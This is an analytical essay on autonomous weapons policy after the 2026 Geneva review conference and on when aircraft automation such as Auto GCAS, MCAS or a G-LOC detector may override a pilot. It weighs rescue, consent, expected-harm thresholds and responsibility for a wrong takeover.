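| Auto GCAS pulls a fighter up | Nobody, as there is no target | No |
| A missile refuses an attack that its operator ordered | Operator | No |
| A fighter finishes an attack on the aircraft its pilot selected | Pilot | No |
| A fighter attacks a formation its pilot identified | Pilot, as a group | Probably not |
| A fighter chooses a new target after its pilot passes out | Software | Yes |

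Auto GCAS is clearly outside the definition because it does not select or engage targets. The missile that refuses an attack is also outside it, as long as a human selects every target. The missile would meet the definition if, after refusing the first target, it looked for another instead of diverting to an empty area. A weapon that already chooses its own targets would still meet the definition if it were given a veto, though the veto could help a state obey the law. The summary by In den Bosch does not mention machines that stop an attack ordered by a human. That is reasonable in a text about limiting machines, but it means that states have not yet said whether they would welcome such a veto.

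A fighter that can choose a new target while its pilot is unconscious is an autonomous weapon on every flight, even if the pilot is awake and approves each shot, because the definition depends on what the aircraft can do. The definition does not ban the attack, but the air force would have to show that people exercised enough judgement and control, and it could use Türkiye's reading to argue that they did. Releasing decoys and evading a missile are clearly self-protection, and a commander could authorise them before take-off. Shooting at an aircraft that has just fired is a debatable case, but attacking an unidentified aircraft that has done nothing hostile is not self-protection.

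Even the Red Cross's stricter proposals might not prevent every such attack. An enemy fighter is a military objective by nature, and software that identifies it by its shape or radar signal targets an aircraft rather than a person. Much would then depend on whether the software could tell an enemy fighter from an airliner and whether anyone could anticipate and limit the attack's effects. The group's summer draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. That rule is probably a greater obstacle to the attack than the definition.

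### What states wanted from the Review Conference

In their September report, the experts recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on their future work. The conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and its main dispute was whether to start negotiating a treaty.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaigners, counted 42 states calling for them in September 2025. A year later there were 76, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 members of the Convention, more than half of its members. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.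 Ukraine, which is at war, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Austria told the preparatory committee that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes, and warned that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

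Russia told the same committee that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Russia is right that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but that law does not specify how a person should control an autonomous weapon, which is the main thing a new agreement could add. If each state sets its own standard, one could accept a soldier who approves every target by reflex, while another could require that the soldier have time and independent information.

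The United States was more positive about the text than about a treaty. On 3 September its delegate called the draft a sufficiently robust basis for further talks and said the main remaining work was to state the law accurately. This is a fair concern, because the Convention's members have not all joined the same treaties. Türkiye, for example, stressed that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on protecting civilians. But the later changes went beyond technical corrections. Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement, and that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

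Israel also opposed the push for binding rules in November. Britain and China were less definite before the conference. Both welcomed the September report and wanted a new mandate that could win consensus, and neither called for a binding treaty in its statement to the preparatory committee.

### Two more years, with the legal form undecided

Disputes over procedure took up much of the conference. Russian objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that the conference never reviewed how well states were carrying out the Convention, as it was meant to.

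Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak, Thöni said some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the states chose a weaker verb. Nakamitsu used "elaborate" when she described the mandate to reporters.

The verb matters because a mandate to negotiate would have implied that the goal was a treaty. Thöni explained that under the compromise, states will draft a text first and then decide whether it is binding, non-binding or a mixture. A mixed text could contain binding bans on weapons that are already illegal but only voluntary measures on human control, which would be close to what Russia wants.

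Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement, but acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had supported in October, according to Anews. They voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and where no single state can block a vote. A resolution on the subject had won 156 votes there in 2025.

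Some of the 163 states that voted for the resolution may not want a treaty. The Red Cross describes the resolution as calling for negotiation of "an instrument", which could be non-binding, and only about 100 countries backed binding rules in Geneva. The General Assembly can adopt a call for negotiations by a large majority even if a few military powers object, but in the Convention, any one of those powers will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028.

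## When a machine may override its operator: the cases compared

States have negotiated over machines that attack without a human, but they have not agreed on when a machine may override its operator. The systems engineers have built or proposed differ in what triggers them, what they may do, how the operator regains control, and what happens when they are wrong.

| System | Trigger | Authority | Hand-back | Harm from a false override | Use of force |
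|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Predicted path meets the terrain | Brief 5 g pull-up | When the path is clear or the pilot cancels | Spoiled attack, or a collision in formation | None |
| Whinnery's G-LOC clock (proposed) | 12 seconds of a hard turn, unless the pilot cancels | Flight path | After a set time | Pilot loses control in a fight | None |
| Garmin Autoland | Button, pressure loss or apparent incapacity | Whole flight, including landing | When a pilot switches it off | Diverted flight | None |
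| Air-Guardian (experimental) | Gaze too far from the network's focus | Full control while active | When the gaze matches again | Alert pilot loses control | None |
| Original MCAS | High reading from one sensor | Repeated nose-down trim | When the crew use the cutout switches | Two crashes, 346 deaths | None |
| MinAI (proposed) | Unexpected sign of protection or surrender | Refuse the attack, divert the missile | None, so the operator must fire again | Lawful attack stopped | Blocks it |
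| Fighter that fights on (hypothetical) | Pilot appears unconscious | Flight path and weapons | Undefined | Deaths of people the pilot had spared | Starts it |

MCAS had no weapons and moved only one control surface, so a ban on machines that use force would not have made it safe. The fighter that continues combat when its pilot is impaired would have authority over weapons, and it would take control based on an inference about the pilot's condition, the least reliable kind of trigger for an override.

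Aircraft makers have long disagreed about whether the pilot or the computer should have the final say when they conflict. Young's *Driving automation* contrasts the "hard protection" of Airbus's A320 and A340, which can override the pilot to prevent an error, with the "soft protection" of Boeing's 777, which helps pilots but cannot override them. Neither approach suits every case, as G-LOC accidents and the 737 MAX crashes show.

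### Rescue and the protection of other people

The simplest argument for a takeover is that it rescues someone who cannot act. A lifeguard does not need permission to pull an unconscious swimmer from the water. A charge of paternalism would not apply under the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, which Wolfendale and Clarke (2008) use in *Paternalism, Consent, and the Use of Experimental Drugs in the Military*. Dworkin defines paternalism as interference with people against their will, justified by the claim that it benefits or protects them, and an unconscious pilot has no will at that moment for the takeover to oppose.

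A disoriented pilot is a harder case because the takeover opposes the pilot's stick inputs but serves the pilot's wish to avoid hitting the ground. The takeover is clearly paternalistic only if an alert pilot understands the danger and keeps diving anyway. Auto GCAS cannot tell these pilots apart, so the argument from rescue does not justify a takeover that the pilot cannot cancel.

A crash can also kill a passenger, a wingman or people on the ground. Many people who reject interference for someone's own good accept it when it prevents harm to others. This justification does not depend on the operator's consent, so a weapon may abort a strike on an ambulance even if its operator objects.

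The best reply is that a wrong takeover also endangers other people. For example, an unneeded pull-up in formation can kill a wingman. The argument therefore supports an override only if the override protects more people than it endangers. The argument is a much weaker reason to let an aircraft attack by itself to protect troops below, because the people it fires at may be bystanders.

### Whether pilots can consent under orders

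A pilot who takes off with a rescue system switched on has, in a sense, agreed beforehand to let it take control. But military pilots fly under orders, so they may not have agreed freely.

The US military's use of drugs in the 1991 Gulf War shows how little formal consent can mean. Because it feared chemical and biological attacks, the military obtained permission to give troops two partially tested drugs without their informed consent. Wolfendale and Clarke report that it issued one, pyridostigmine bromide, to 696,562 troops, and that unit commanders decided who took it. The other, a botulism vaccine, was officially voluntary, but 88 percent of the troops who took it said nobody had told them they could refuse.

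Wolfendale and Clarke nevertheless defend compulsory protective drugs. They argue that volunteers implicitly consent to whatever is necessary for the military's legitimate purposes, as long as the military takes reasonable steps to reduce the risks to them. Recruits do not need to know every detail in advance. Few know about high-g training, for example, yet air forces require it of pilots. This consent does not allow an officer to use soldiers as household servants, and the military's duty of care generally rules out using them in medical experiments.

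On this account, an air force may require Auto GCAS, which serves both the mission and the pilot's survival. It would have more trouble justifying software that gets a better shot by making the pilot pass out, because that increases the risk to the pilot. The account also limits experiments on pilots, so a squadron should ask its pilots before letting an unproven gaze detector take control mainly to collect data.

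The main military argument against asking for consent is that soldiers must act together quickly. That is a good reason not to ask for consent under fire, but it does not apply to a setting a pilot can choose before take-off. Wolfendale and Clarke themselves suggest that a less paternalistic force could ask for consent before a particularly dangerous mission.

People may not consent freely even when they have a right to refuse. In Chatham House's *Supersoldiers* (2021), Héloïse Goodley explains that commanders cannot force soldiers to take drugs and that soldiers may refuse inoculation. But Chatham House also warns that extra pay and medals could cloud consent to performance-enhancing drugs, and that division between soldiers who take them and soldiers who refuse could damage the unit. If a squadron gave its best missions only to pilots who accepted a risky takeover mode, their consent would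 be less free.

### Respect for the pilot's judgement

Another objection is that overriding pilots disrespects their judgement. Doctors once made decisions for patients in a similar way. Wolfendale and Clarke describe how the physician Jay Katz argued against this in 1984, saying that many medical decisions are personal and that patients can make them with proper advice. The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?* applies the idea to driverless cars. It warns of "paternalism by design" if engineers decide for passengers whether a car should sacrifice them to save someone else.

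This objection is strongest when a takeover settles a question of values, such as whether to fly dangerously low to help soldiers under attack. Whether a dive will end in the ground is mostly a question of fact, and software can calculate the answer better than a frightened pilot. Auto GCAS leaves the decision to fly low to the pilot until the last moment, but an aircraft that abandoned the mission as soon as it suspected impairment would take that decision away from the pilot.

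Frequent overrides can also harm the operator. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that systems that often override their users can weaken the users' sense of agency, lead to learned helplessness and erode their skills. The warning comes partly from rehabilitation, where patients use such systems for far longer than a few seconds. This is a minor concern for Auto GCAS, which rarely activates, but it would be a serious one for a gaze detector that took over every hour or two.

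Soldiers also knowingly accept risks that civilians may refuse. A pilot might decide that saving a ground unit is worth a small chance of hitting a hillside, and a machine that prevents the attack replaces the pilot's tolerance for risk with its designers'. But a pilot who accepts the danger of an attack has not agreed to die from fainting during it. The aircraft and the wingman are also not the pilot's to risk. A cancel switch resolves most of this conflict, because a pilot who means to continue can use it.

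An enemy that understands what triggers a takeover could exploit it. False navigation signals might make the software wrongly place the aircraft near a mountain, and an enemy might force a pilot into hard turns that trigger a system that treats high g as a sign of G-LOC. Designers can reply that enemies deceive human pilots too, and that software can compare several sensors and leave the controls alone when they disagree. This safeguard protects an alert pilot, but it also lets an enemy disable the rescue system by making the sensors disagree, so commanders need to know when the system is unavailable.

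### Narayanan's test for taking over and handing back

Narayanan (2019) tries to turn these arguments into a calculation in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*. His software monitors a car's speed, its position in the lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. It scores whether taking control would be "right", meaning that the situation creates a duty to act, and whether it would be "good", meaning that the consequences are acceptable, including the driver's loss of autonomy.

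The software uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A speed of 40 mph or less is entirely low risk, 80 mph or more is entirely high risk, and 60 mph is half low risk and half high risk. Under its rules, taking control is right and good if all three readings are high risk, and wrong and bad if all three are low risk. Each rule is only as strong as its weakest condition, so at 60 mph the takeover rule has a strength of at most 0.5, even if the car is very close to another vehicle and leaving its lane.

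A controller combines the two scores into a single score from 1 to 10. The car should take control at 6 or above and leave the driver in charge below 5, and scores in between are a grey area. In a simulation of 308 sampled moments, 61 scored high enough for a takeover, 227 scored too low and 20 fell in the grey area. A learning algorithm then used these results to derive a simpler rule that permits a takeover when the distance and lane readings are both risky and the speed is above about 66 mph.

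Narayanan uses the same scores to decide when the car should return control. Out of respect for the driver's autonomy, it should do so once the readings return to the range in which a takeover would be wrong. The software never checks the driver's condition, so it would return control to a driver who was still unconscious as soon as the road was clear.

The method also has gaps in how it treats risk. If the car is about to leave the road at 90 mph with no vehicle ahead, the readings are neither all high risk nor all low risk. Neither rule applies, so the result falls in the grey area, although the driver plainly needs help. The "right" and "good" scores also use the same three readings and almost the same rules. The software therefore has no separate information about the driver's autonomy, and the two scores can rarely conflict the way moral duties and consequences do.

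Narayanan chose the numbers for demonstration and tested the idea only in simulation. He suggests that such software could at first generate comments on the vehicle's behaviour without any power to control it. Testing a fighter's takeover rule this way would also be sensible, because investigators could count how often the rule would have interrupted a healthy pilot.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives the human more protection. Its rule compares the expected future costs of human and machine control. The machine can take over from the human only if both agree, but the human can take control back without the machine's agreement. The rule also accounts for alert operators intervening earlier than tired or trusting ones. It works well for a conscious operator, but an unconscious pilot cannot agree to a takeover and would need to have done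 so before the flight.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive, a document that could record such an agreement. A commander approves this set of instructions before an autonomous system goes where humans can't direct it in time. The directive states what the system may do, in which conditions and missions, how much risk the commander accepts, who is responsible for each function and what the system must record.

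Devitt wants commanders to prepare in a way modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Together with lawyers, engineers and other experts, commanders would work through the system's decisions in simulation, slowing down events too fast to follow and speeding up those too slow to hold anyone's attention.

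A pilot who consents to a rescue resembles the patient more closely than Devitt's commander does, because the pilot decides what may happen to their own body, while the commander decides what a machine may do to other people. In a directive, the pilot could authorise a pull-up near the ground and a gentler recovery higher up. The pilot could also specify whether the aircraft may evade a missile with a turn that would prolong their unconsciousness.

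Medical directives are valid only if patients understand the choice and make it freely. A pilot would likewise need to know how often the system takes over wrongly, which nobody has measured in flight for G-LOC detectors. Devitt says directives carry more legal weight when patients have discussed them at length with experts, and warns against decisions that become a "box ticking ritual". Ticking a box on a long pre-flight checklist would be weak evidence that a pilot had consented.

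Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve important outcomes, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every situation. A pull-up is far easier to plan for, since the ground does not move and the pilot's wishes are unlikely to change in a few seconds. Air combat is more like illness, because a missile, a wingman or a civilian aircraft can change the situation at any moment.

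It is also unclear how a pilot should revoke the directive. Patients may change their minds while they can still decide, but a pilot who has just woken from G-LOC may press the cancel switch while confused. The aircraft then has to follow either the earlier decision or the present command. The earlier decision deserves more weight when the ground is close, but giving it that weight makes it especially important that an alert pilot can cancel a mistaken takeover.

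The comparison fails completely for an attack on a new target. Patients can accept or refuse treatment for themselves, but they cannot consent to an operation on a stranger. Likewise, a pilot's directive cannot give consent on behalf of the people an aircraft might kill. Devitt argues only that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, it should have a directive that explains the justification and shows who is accountable. She does not claim that the directive makes an attack legitimate.

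### The expected-harm rule

A machine that is unsure whether its pilot is impaired has to weigh two possible mistakes. One rule is to take over if:

p × harm of not acting > (1 − p) × harm of a wrong takeover

Here p is the probability that the pilot is impaired. The harm of not acting includes only harm that a takeover would prevent, so a death that would happen either way does not count. If p is 9 percent, as it is when the hypothetical gaze detector sounds an alarm, a takeover is justified only if failing to act would be about ten times as harmful as a wrong takeover, because 0.91 ÷ 0.09 is about 10.

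Doctors use the same reasoning when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Before giving chemotherapy, the doctor wants to be almost certain of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, express the required probability as:

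threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent.

Suppose a pilot's death and the loss of the aircraft count as 1,000 units of harm. On a training flight, an alarm indicates G-LOC and the aircraft can level off by itself. If the pilot is unconscious, doing nothing carries a one in five chance of a fatal crash that levelling off would prevent, an expected harm of 200 units. If the pilot is conscious and flying alone, a takeover only interrupts the exercise, which counts as one unit. In close formation, a mistaken takeover also has a one in 50 chance of causing a collision that kills two pilots, which raises the expected harm to 41 units.

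In combat, the aircraft could instead evade a missile. Suppose this lowers an unconscious pilot's chance of being hit from 60 to 30 percent, which prevents 300 units of harm. If the pilot is awake and already evading, suppose its interference raises the chance of a hit from 30 to 40 percent, which adds 100 units of harm.

| Situation | p | p × harm of not acting | (1 − p) × harm of a wrong takeover | Take over? |
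|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, alone | 9% | 18 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Training, close formation | 9% | 18 | 37 | No |
| Missile evasion | 9% | 27 | 91 | No |
| Missile evasion | 67% | 201 | 33 | Yes |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the same alarm can justify a takeover in one situation and not in another. In the missile example, the threshold is 25 percent. The fourth row uses the share of true alarms from the earlier combat example, where the pilot was impaired for one minute in every 50.

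Other safeguards change the result too. If Auto GCAS would prevent nine in ten of the training deaths, levelling off early prevents only 20 units of harm, and the benefit for a pilot flying alone falls to about twice the harm caused. Levelling off is also the wrong response, even when the pilot is certainly unconscious, if it makes an incoming missile more likely to hit.

Auto GCAS needs a different version of the rule because it does not estimate whether the pilot is impaired. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, when the bad outcome is part of the diagnosis. They assume the condition is present and set a threshold for the risk of the outcome. The threshold is the harm of treatment, as a fraction of the harm of the outcome, divided by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. If a pull-up does 1 percent as much harm as a crash and prevents 90 percent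 of crashes, it is worthwhile once the risk of a crash exceeds 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 percent.

The rule assumes that no better information is available. A machine with time to spare could prompt the pilot or wait another second, which is often better than choosing immediately. The value of p may also be badly wrong, because nobody knows how often pilots become impaired in each kind of flying. People also weigh the harms differently. A pilot who considers a wrong takeover twice as bad as the missile example assumes would set the threshold for takeover at a probability of 40 percent instead of 25, and could record that preference before the flight.

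More seriously, the rule adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test: a system's use is acceptable only if nobody it affects could reasonably object. A wingman might reasonably object to a takeover that protects the pilot by shifting most of the danger to the rest of the formation, even if the total harm is lower.

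The rule also can't show that an action is permissible. If the pilot's life is given a high enough value, the rule could favour shooting at an unidentified aircraft that is probably hostile, but that result would not give the software a right to kill the people on board. The rule is useful for choosing among rescues and evasive manoeuvres that are already acceptable, and much less useful for deciding whom to attack.

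### Who answers for a wrong takeover

Suppose a sensor wrongly reports G-LOC during training in close formation. The aircraft levels off by itself and hits a wingman, who dies. The pilot is awake but has only half a second to react.

The pilot is probably the least responsible person, though the easiest to blame. Devitt lists three usual conditions for moral responsibility: freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. In half a second, a pilot has little of any of them. The pilot would still be at fault for ignoring a known sensor defect or an order to switch the system off when flying in formation.

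A cancel switch can make the blame less fair, because a pilot who expects blame for cancelling a correct takeover may hesitate to cancel a false one. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), a speaker named Ito says it is "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong".

Ichaso, writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, expects responsibility to fall on the commander who ordered the mission. That is fair if the commander knew the system's rate of false alarms and could have forbidden its use in formation flight. But Devitt argues that commanders given only partial information, chosen to serve someone's agenda, are not morally responsible for the decision. If the manufacturer hid the false alarms, it should take most of the blame.

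Designers are responsible for the trigger, the manoeuvre and the means of cancelling it. A false alarm is not necessarily their fault, because no detector is perfect and the air force may have knowingly accepted the error rate. They are at fault if they let a single unreliable sensor trigger a manoeuvre that could cause a collision, or if they expected pilots to use the system in formation but did not test it there.

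The certifier's responsibility depends on the evidence that the system is safe. Safety engineers often present this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with its assumptions stated. Britain's offshore industry adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. If the assurance case for the takeover system covered only solo flights, whoever allowed its use in formation should answer for that decision. If the case included formation flights without good evidence, the certifier should have rejected it.

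The state chose to buy the system and send people up in it, so it owes the wingman's family an explanation and compensation even if no individual did anything wrong. A speaker in the Chatham House discussion argues, in relation to drugged soldiers, that a state's legitimacy in using force depends on its ability to control that force. The same reasoning applies to machines that take control from soldiers.

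With so many people involved, it may still be hard to find anyone who had enough control to be responsible. The Conversation's *Five things to consider before speed limiters are added to cars* calls this a responsibility gap and gives the example of a limiter that brakes while the driver presses the accelerator. Before the first flight, an air force could narrow the gap by naming who approved the trigger, the permitted manoeuvres and the conditions of use. Devitt describes Australia's system of control for weapons, which follows decisions from design and testing to deployment and targeting, and requires an auditable record.

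### Conditions for a rightful takeover

These arguments suggest seven conditions for a takeover, but each is disputed, and some matter more than others.

A machine should take over only when necessary. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (2009) would leave the human in charge until there is grave risk, and then let the automation act only to restore a safe state. The dispute is over how early a risk counts as grave. Acting at the last moment, as Auto GCAS does, avoids many false takeovers, but acting earlier may help an unconscious pilot wake sooner.

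Reliable detection is also essential, but no single accuracy figure can serve as the standard, because an error rate that is acceptable for a pilot flying alone may be far too high in formation. What the machine should detect is also debatable. Auto GCAS meets the condition by reliably detecting an imminent crash, without determining whether the pilot is impaired.

Narrow authority limits the harm from errors that designers did not foresee, which is why Boeing restricted the revised MCAS to one command at a time. But a pilot whose oxygen supply has failed may need an aircraft that can fly itself for an hour and land. It therefore seems better to limit what the machine may do than to keep every takeover short. Autoland, for example, has complete authority over the flight but can use it only to land the aircraft safely.

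There is less agreement on when the machine should hand back control. Under Jalaeian and colleagues' rule, users can always take full control, so even a confused pilot who demanded the aircraft would get it back. A "prompt" return should therefore mean as soon as the operator is fit, not as soon as the danger has passed. No existing sensor can reliably establish fitness after G-LOC, so a deliberate response to a cue may be the best available test.

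Prior consent strengthens the case for a rescue but is not always necessary. A weapon that spares an ambulance does not need its operator's agreement, and an air force may require a rescue system that protects other crews. Consent matters most when the takeover adds to the pilot's own risk.

Responsibility should be traceable to people who understood the system and could have changed it. The tracing condition requires only one informed person, which is too few, but not everyone can understand every detail. It is reasonable to require each person to understand the part they approve or may have to correct.

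The strictest condition is that a takeover must not start a new use of force. Whether self-defence should be an exception is disputed. The exception is easiest to justify when the target is an incoming missile, because nobody is on board. When the target is another crewed aircraft, the software would be choosing whom to kill, and its own pilot's unconsciousness is a reason to let it fly the aircraft but not to let it make that choice.
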